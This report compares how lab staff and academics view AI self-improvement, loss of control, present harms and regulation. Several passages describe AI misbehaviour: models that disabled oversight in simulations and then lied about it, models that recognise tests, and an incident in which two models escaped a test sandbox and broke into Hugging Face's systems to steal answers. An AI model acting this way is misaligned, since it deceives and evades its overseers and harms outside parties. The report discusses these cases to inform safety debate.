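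Half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep their best research models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reasons given for secrecy were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use chips the lab needed for research. Those who expected release pointed to the labs' need for revenue. A year later, Anthropic had several unreleased models, though delaying a release by a few months is much less secretive than never releasing a model.

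Participants were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if a lab crosses them. A forecaster at a non-profit pointed out that a precise limit, such as a test score, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Several participants preferred requiring labs to report how much of their research they had automated.

### How each side explains the other

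Frontier-lab staff attribute much of the difference to experience. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another and remembered which arguments had proved wrong. All the current lab staff in the study said their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves, and found it "ironic" that academics seemed less informed than many politicians.

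Academics said their profession had learned to be suspicious. AI researchers have made large promises for decades and often failed to keep them, and peer review rewards people who find faults. One professor summed up the attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Sceptics also noted that labs have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will soon do, because they depend on investors.

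Some academics may keep quiet to protect their careers. One doctoral student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics feared losing their funding. If they are right, public statements make academics look more sceptical than they are. The groups still differed in confidential interviews, which should reduce this problem.

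Participants at the labs also mentioned a selection effect, in which academics who strongly believe in rapid progress often leave to join a lab. The four former lab researchers could in principle help separate this effect from the influence of the job, but their views were mixed, and people who leave labs may have differed from their colleagues all along.

The split may depend as much on whether researchers work in Silicon Valley as on whether they work for a company. A professor in China said that Chinese AI companies focused mainly on applications and making money, and that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away. Participants with experience of Germany and the United Kingdom described similar doubts. These are impressions from a few people, but if they are accurate, many company researchers outside California would agree with the academics.

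### What the interviews can establish

The sample was not random, and how the team recruited participants probably affected the results. People who publish on self-improving AI, or attend workshops about it, are more likely than most researchers to take the idea seriously. The academics in the study may therefore be less sceptical than academics in general, which would make the true gap wider. The team also found some participants through the study's funder, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains safety researchers. This could help explain why 20 of the 25 were so concerned. Few people in the much larger UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry, though that question was different.

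The small sample is another problem. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and three of the nine academics had seen a clear path. Even if the two groups thought alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Six of the nine academics were also doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, so career stage could explain some of the difference.

Field alone developed the categories for sorting the interviews, and the team did not measure how often a second person would have sorted them the same way. To compare groups, the team had Anthropic's Claude read each transcript and classify the participant's position. The results also contain some inconsistencies. For example, the study's summary reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced systems for internal use, while the detailed results report 10 of 20. The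 interviews are therefore much better evidence of people's reasons than of how many people hold each view.

### Chips, data and judgement

Participants who doubted an explosion usually accepted that AI would help with research, but expected other constraints to limit progress. Compute came up in eleven interviews. A lab with a million AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, sometimes in large training runs. Data came up in five interviews, including one with a lab researcher who thought it might limit how far self-improvement could go.

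A simple formula shows why automating one part of the work is not enough. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the speed. For a larger speedup, AI has to take over other tasks, such as deciding what to try.

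Fifteen participants, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can already generate plenty of both. Researchers call this ability "research taste". Taste also affects how much compute matters, because a lab that picks the right experiments needs to run fewer of them.

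### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two long essays from April 2025 became the standard statements of the opposing expectations. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a fictional American lab. At the start of 2027, the lab's AI can do research tasks under human direction. It then runs open-ended projects by itself on thousands of chips, and later improves itself faster than people can follow. By the end of the year, it is far more capable than any human.

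Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They treated inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Electric motors did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around them, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

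Many of the essays' predictions are compatible. A lab could invent powerful systems in 2027 while most hospitals were still deciding whether to buy the models of 2025. The essays disagree about whether a very capable AI could get around such slow institutions. In *AI 2027*, such an AI soon designs new robots and directs their mass production. Narayanan and Kapoor think people and organisations will continue to limit the pace, and can keep control of AI while it spreads.

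Their argument fits AI research poorly, because frontier labs face few of the usual barriers to adoption. The people who build the tool also use it, they need no licence to do so, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. Adoption could therefore be very fast in the one industry where the feedback loop depends on it.

### METR's time horizons

Participants in the interviews often cited METR's measurements as evidence of progress. METR's staff pay skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and record how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. One way to write the curve that METR fits is

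P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though agents usually finish them much sooner. The AI succeeds in about half its attempts at such tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

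Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

People who extrapolated the trend have made good forecasts. One lab researcher in the 2025 interviews planned around the horizon doubling every four months. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that rate gives just over 30 hours in November 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Soon afterwards, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). With a month left in the year, her original number looks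 close, although METR has since changed the tasks.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

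The tasks also differ from ordinary research. Most have clear instructions and an answer that a computer can score, and the people whose times were used for comparison had no previous knowledge of the project. A researcher who has worked on a system for years would often be faster. METR acknowledges that AI does worse on messier tasks.

METR therefore added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it checked whether progress had sped up on several measures. The three where it had were mostly about programming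 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and labs can easily use reinforcement learning.

### Does AI make researchers faster?

A model can pass difficult tests without saving its users any time. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and they took 19% longer on those tasks. They expected beforehand that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20%.

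The slowdown is weak evidence about the much stronger tools of late 2026. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed may stay relevant for longer, because companies often rely on what their staff report. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found that a survey of Anthropic employees provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and mentioned its own earlier findings that people answer such questions poorly.

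Repeating the 2025 trial became difficult as AI improved. METR's follow-up pointed towards a speed-up, but many programmers kept certain tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the follow-up would have underestimated the benefit.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which every participant used AI, with the model assigned at random. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the pilot compares one model with another, it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task, where success can be measured by timing the program.

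### Can AI judge research ideas?

The forecast in *AI 2027* depends heavily on AI becoming better than people at choosing experiments. Otherwise, *AI 2027* predicts sharply diminishing returns, because chips are limited and experiments take time.

The TASTE benchmark tests a related skill, judging research proposals. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model must pick the one experienced researchers preferred in each pair. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model in the original test, Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at a low one. Random guessing would score 50% on average and reach 60% about one time in 25.

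Human experts also found the task hard. At first they agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Agreement improved after they discussed their scores and the team dropped the less confident ones. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would succeed, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. Choosing between two finished proposals is also a different skill from thinking of a new direction, which the Stanford student doubted language models could do.

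### Evidence from inside the labs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

More detailed figures followed in November. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

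The writer Ramez Naam used these data to argue against both *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI should be able to complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from general benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

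The gap is real but smaller than this comparison suggests. METR's figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, so its figure for 80% must be lower. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two results (46% success at about three hours and 80% at 12 minutes) gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's figure is about 12 times as long, compared with Naam's headline ratio of 133. The calculation is rough, because the two results may cover different tasks. The result also suggests that task length affects success less in real work than in METR's tests, since OpenAI's agents fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones.

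Results seem similar for work outside AI development. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a model can score well on a benchmark and still be far from being a useful worker.

The best evidence for the feedback loop comes from a METR study at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this acceleration several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The result surprised METR's team, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt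 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Mowshowitz and Naam can reach opposite conclusions about the same scenario because they test different parts of it. Agents that fail at many tasks can still double a lab's speed if they are cheap and people catch their mistakes. By the formula for partial automation, speed also at most about doubles when AI takes over half the work, so a doubling does not show that the loop can continue without people. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

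The study also supports the lab staff's claim that they see things outsiders cannot. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have concluded that there was one jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models included.

Outsiders still can't check most of the key evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

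## Which dangers does each side take seriously?

If AI takes over much of the work of AI research, the people running a lab may stop understanding the systems it produces. Some researchers think this could leave nobody able to control AI. Others worry more about what companies and governments already do with it, and still others expect ordinary precautions to keep this powerful technology under control. All three positions have supporters in both universities and companies.

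### Losing control of advanced AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely difficult or impossible to regain. For that to happen, a system would have to be able to undermine control and tend to do so, and people would have to give it enough access to do damage.

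An AI system could develop this tendency even though no company would want it to, because developers don't write goals into a neural network. They reward certain behaviour during training and can't be sure what the network has learned from the rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place instead. In another experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

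If the argument about instrumental convergence is right, a system with a slightly wrong goal could also resist correction. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Tests may miss the problem, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In laboratory simulations, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Because a disaster on this scale might be permanent, supporters of this position think even a small chance of it deserves a great deal of work.

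In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, were taking a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models broke out, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second victim.

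The models pursued a high score when OpenAI wanted an honest one. The coin experiment showed the same kind of failure on a much smaller scale. The incident was still far from a permanent loss of control. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the test.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are the best-known academics who hold this position. Its supporters in companies include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by frontier-lab employees, Gao compared AI that improves itself to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

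### Putting present harms first

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two years later, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a picture of a shoplifter.

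Harms like these have identifiable victims, and usually an identifiable company or agency caused the harm. Legislators can address such harms without first predicting what AI will be like in ten years. Those who put present harms first also think that talk of AI escaping control draws attention away from the people who control it now.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

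Concentrated power is part of the same complaint. After Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Amba Kak, who heads the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that industry had captured the whole conversation. In the institute's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited but Meaningful Progress*, she warned that if companies set the tone, regulation would entrench their interests.

Bender, who supports this position, is a university professor, while Mitchell went on to work for Hugging Face. Laura Weidinger, a Google scientist known for her research on the social harms of language models, shares many of the same concerns. She also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, with a comment about governance and the public interest, which shows that a researcher can take more than one kind of danger seriously.

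People who fear losing control of AI rarely deny these harms, but they rank them lower. Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were less serious than the possibility that AI would become more intelligent than people and take over. Evidence alone can't settle that ranking, because it depends on how much weight to give an uncertain catastrophe against a smaller but certain harm. Some measures would help with both. For example, a broadly written law requiring companies to report incidents would cover a biased hiring system as well as an escaped AI agent.

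### Why Gebru left Google

Gebru's departure from Google is the best-known dispute over how freely a company's researchers can criticise its technology. In 2020, when she co-led the ethical AI team, she and her colleagues submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to a conference. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

Gebru replied with conditions, such as learning who had objected and why, and said that if Google did not meet them she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to an internal group. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

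Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also complained that the team had sent it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers that quickly. The conference's referees accepted the paper. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

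The two sides still disagree about Gebru's conduct and Google's motives. But even by Google's account, managers overruled the researchers over a paper that criticised a technology central to the business. A university department would rarely have that power over a professor. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and had asked researchers in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light.

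Gebru later founded an independent research institute, DAIR. Her case is evidence about what Google let its staff publish in 2020, but it is little evidence of what most of them believed.

### AI as a manageable technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread slowly, also think people can manage its dangers as they have managed those of electricity. Their main claim, as summarised in 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that both benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, so organisations and governments have many chances to intervene after a developer has built a model.

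To prevent misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in defences like spam filters than in training a model to refuse. If a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email, the model can't distinguish fraud from marketing, because the text may be identical. But an email provider can see who sent the email, how many people received it and where its links lead. For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs and monitoring what it does with them.

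They also argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies, as some who fear a loss of control recommend, would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Those who put present harms first agree on this point.

While he was at Meta, Yann LeCun took a similar view to the two academics. Andrew Ng, who has worked at Google, Baidu and Stanford, also took a similar view. He said in 2015 that he worried about killer robots no more than he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

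AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects much faster progress than they do, but says its biggest disagreement with them is about the basic way AI will develop. It thinks AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overturn any calculation about what it can't do. The Hugging Face break-in also counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment, because one of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

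A defender could answer that running an agent in a badly sealed environment is a kind of deployment, and that better security would have prevented this incident. That is probably true, but whether better security will prevent future incidents depends on whether defences improve as fast as models' ability to breach them.

These opposing views resemble two clusters of opinion in Field's survey, where some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and others saw it as an uncontrollable agent. People who held one belief in a cluster tended to hold the others. For instance, those who thought of future AI as software without goals also tended to think that people could always turn it off.

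### Who signed the public statements?

Three statements show which prominent people are worried, and how far support changes with the request.

| Date | What the signatories wanted | Support in frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A global effort to reduce the risk of extinction from AI | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | 15 current staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |
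| July 2026 | US support for international tools that could slow automated AI research | About 1,100 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the first days |

The 2023 statement, Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first six people listed are three professors (Hinton, Bengio and Dawn Song) and three lab heads (Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Amodei). Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) includes professors and executives among the main signatories, but no leaders from Meta. By 2026 Song was a vice president at Meta, and she signed the employees' statement in that role.

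*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the supporters of the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. In *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), the Future of Life Institute counted six signatories at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them corporate leaders. The only corporate leader to sign from the companies it checked was the chief executive of the Chinese lab Z.ai.

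Within a year, many more lab employees signed a milder request. Andrew Trask, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google. Using LinkedIn headcounts, he put these at 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of staff. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

The professors and lab heads who signed in 2023 agreed that the danger was serious, but the lab heads did not join the professors in asking for a ban in 2025. The sectors divided more clearly over the ban than over the danger itself. Company leaders would have been asking governments to forbid something their own firms were trying to build.

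The signatures are weak evidence of average opinion in either sector. Nobody knows how many people saw each statement and declined to sign, and a person may decline because of the wording, the organisers or an employer's likely reaction. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), 267 of the 1,134 people on the employees' statement were anonymous on 28 July. The named signatories included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so the totals are not counts of researchers. Open letters can also attract false signatures, such as those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on the 2023 pause letter.

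Organisers also choose words that many people can accept. The 2023 sentence gives no probability, so people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and at 50% could both sign it. The 2026 statement refers to "emerging risks", which could mean a hacked company or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers made the wording ambiguous on purpose and were right to do so.

People can also sign for different reasons. Daron Acemoglu, an economist known for doubting AI's effect on productivity, supported the 2025 ban. In July 2026 he told Guggenheim (*AI's Economic Reckoning*, 2026) that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade, a worry that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

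### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit, and Bengio chairs it. Of the 33 other writers of the 2026 edition, 14 list a university affiliation, four a research institute and none a frontier lab. Eighteen companies reviewed a draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Academics and non-profits therefore did most of the work, but their views differed. Kapoor was a writer, and Narayanan, Hinton and Russell were senior advisers.

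Bengio and colleagues report, without giving a probability, that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible and others think it likely enough to deserve attention. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them.

They also judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, because agents failed at long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. That evidence was from before December 2025. METR's 50% time horizon for the best public models is now up to 27 hours, and OpenAI's models have since broken out of a real test environment. Part of the judgement is therefore out of date.

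The choice of topics matters to those who put present harms first. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition drops these to focus on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a United Nations panel is studying AI's broader effects. It still covers fraud, sexual images made without consent and job losses. A critic could reasonably see the narrower scope as a sign that frontier risks are taking attention away from older ones, although the editors can reply that it would waste effort for two panels to study the same topics.

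### How SB 1047 divided both sectors

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, forced people to say which precautions they would accept. It covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

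Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, opposed it. She thought developers could not foresee every misuse of a model, and that liability would discourage them from releasing the open-weight models that universities depend on. No university could afford to train a model above the threshold, so the bill would have affected academics only indirectly.

Companies also disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic obtained amendments that weakened it, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs urged the governor to sign it, some of them against their employers' position. LeCun, then at Meta, campaigned against it.

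On both sides, some researchers in academic or non-profit posts had financial interests that could have affected their independence. Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that fought the bill. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill. He had also co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might have gained from the audits. He gave up his stake after critics pointed this out.

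Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, even though a small model used in a hospital or power grid might be more dangerous than a large one doing harmless work. His reasoning resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's. He then asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of what California should do instead, and they recommended greater transparency. In September 2025, he signed a milder law, SB 53.

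| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (law since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Developers using more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent disaster | Publish one and follow it |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
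| Annual outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and New York later passed a similar law. In September 2026, sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called that summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

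### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful. The company might also be hoping for regulatory capture, in this case rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The AI Daily Brief listed this suspicion among the first criticisms of the 2026 employees' statement.

The main reply is that people without a lab's commercial interests give similar warnings. Russell was warning about superhuman AI in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton became much more outspoken after he left Google. Bengio, who runs a non-profit called LawZero, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that there was now evidence for several dangers that had been theoretical a year earlier. All three have interests of their own, since concern about AI brings attention and can attract donations to a professor's projects. But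 they don't sell the models, and two of them wanted a ban that would hurt every company that sells them.

This reply shows that the argument about losing control is more than an advertisement, but not why any particular company repeats it. The companies' behaviour is better evidence of their motives. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing system in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. This is more consistent with a company that likes regulation in general but resists specific rules than with a simple attempt to obtain regulation.

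Anthropic's record is also mixed. It supported SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on companies like itself rather than on small competitors, the opposite of what one would expect from regulatory capture. But it also wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which companies train their models on the output of a competitor's model. Restricting distillation could both improve security and protect Anthropic's sales. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models, though the company says it has never wanted to ban them.

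Warnings can also cost a company money. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden software flaws, which alarmed the US government, according to Axios. Export controls later forced the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. That loss makes it less likely that the warning was a marketing tactic, although Anthropic may not have foreseen the suspension.

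Critics also ask why companies that fear a race don't stop. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma: everyone might be safer if all of them slowed down, but a company that slows alone loses its place to a rival. Under those conditions, a sincere company and a cynical one would both keep building. Either could also sign a statement calling for governments to solve the problem, so signing is weak evidence of sincerity.

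### Do academics dismiss risks they have not studied?

The opposite charge is that academic sceptics reject arguments they don't know. Field's survey gives this some support. Most academics were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and people who knew such terms better tended to worry slightly more. But few company researchers had heard of the theory either, so the charge would apply to both sectors.

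Safety researchers in the same survey also knew less than others about some of the harder ideas in ordinary machine learning, and the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with engineering concepts. A safety researcher could attribute low concern about the danger to not reading the theory, but a sceptic could equally argue that people who don't build systems overestimate them.

The charge is weakest against the best-known sceptics. LeCun has argued about these risks with Hinton and Bengio for years. Thomas Dietterich declined to take the AI Impacts survey because of how it framed extinction, but he was a senior adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Narayanan and Kapoor contributed to the same report and publicly debated the *AI 2027* team.

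## What safety research does each side do?

Published papers show what researchers work on more reliably than their statements about the dangers of AI do. Company papers concentrate on making models behave as intended and on testing them, while university papers include much more work on bias. Neither sector has published much about what happens once people rely on AI at work or in private life.

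### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, NYU, Stanford and Washington). The study classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, a broad category that includes bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment.

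Because many papers have authors at several institutions, Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which gives each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If a paper with 100 citations has two authors at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the sample, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper and 50 citations, and Stanford for a quarter of a paper and 25 citations. The remaining quarter is not counted.

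| January 2020 to March 2025, adjusted for authorship | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Safety and reliability papers | 255 | 438 |
| Average citations per generative AI paper | 78 | 22 |

Safety made up about 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The universities still published more safety papers in total.

The citation averages cover all generative AI research, not only safety. They also hide large differences between companies. OpenAI averaged 278 citations per paper and Microsoft 32, hardly more than the University of Washington's 30. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations in total than any of the six universities. Citations measure attention more than quality, and a company gains some because other researchers who use its models cite the papers that describe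 them.

Alignment and testing dominated the companies' safety research. University researchers focused far more on ethics and bias, studying, for example, whether a model's errors vary with a person's race, income or language. Such errors matter when a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to see first, or a bank uses one to score loan applications. Strauss and colleagues write that only academics now pay attention to bias, but this is an overstatement, since they also cite DeepMind's research on the social harms of language models.

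Companies and universities were more alike in how they tested models. Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the testing papers, and only about 15% to 35% of the papers dealt substantially with systems in real use. The proportion was roughly the same in both sectors.

### Problems with the count

The six universities are among the richest and best connected in the United States, so their research may resemble company research more than a typical university's does. The sample has no universities from China or Europe.

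Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing", then used an OpenAI model to judge whether each remaining paper was safety research and which of eight categories it belonged to. Each paper could have only one category, so a paper on testing for racial bias might count as either testing or ethics. They name three different OpenAI models in different places, which makes the procedure hard to repeat exactly.

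The count leaves out system cards, so it understates company testing. The data also omit the about 13,000 citations to a well-known OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. Including them would raise the company average from 78 to about 87.

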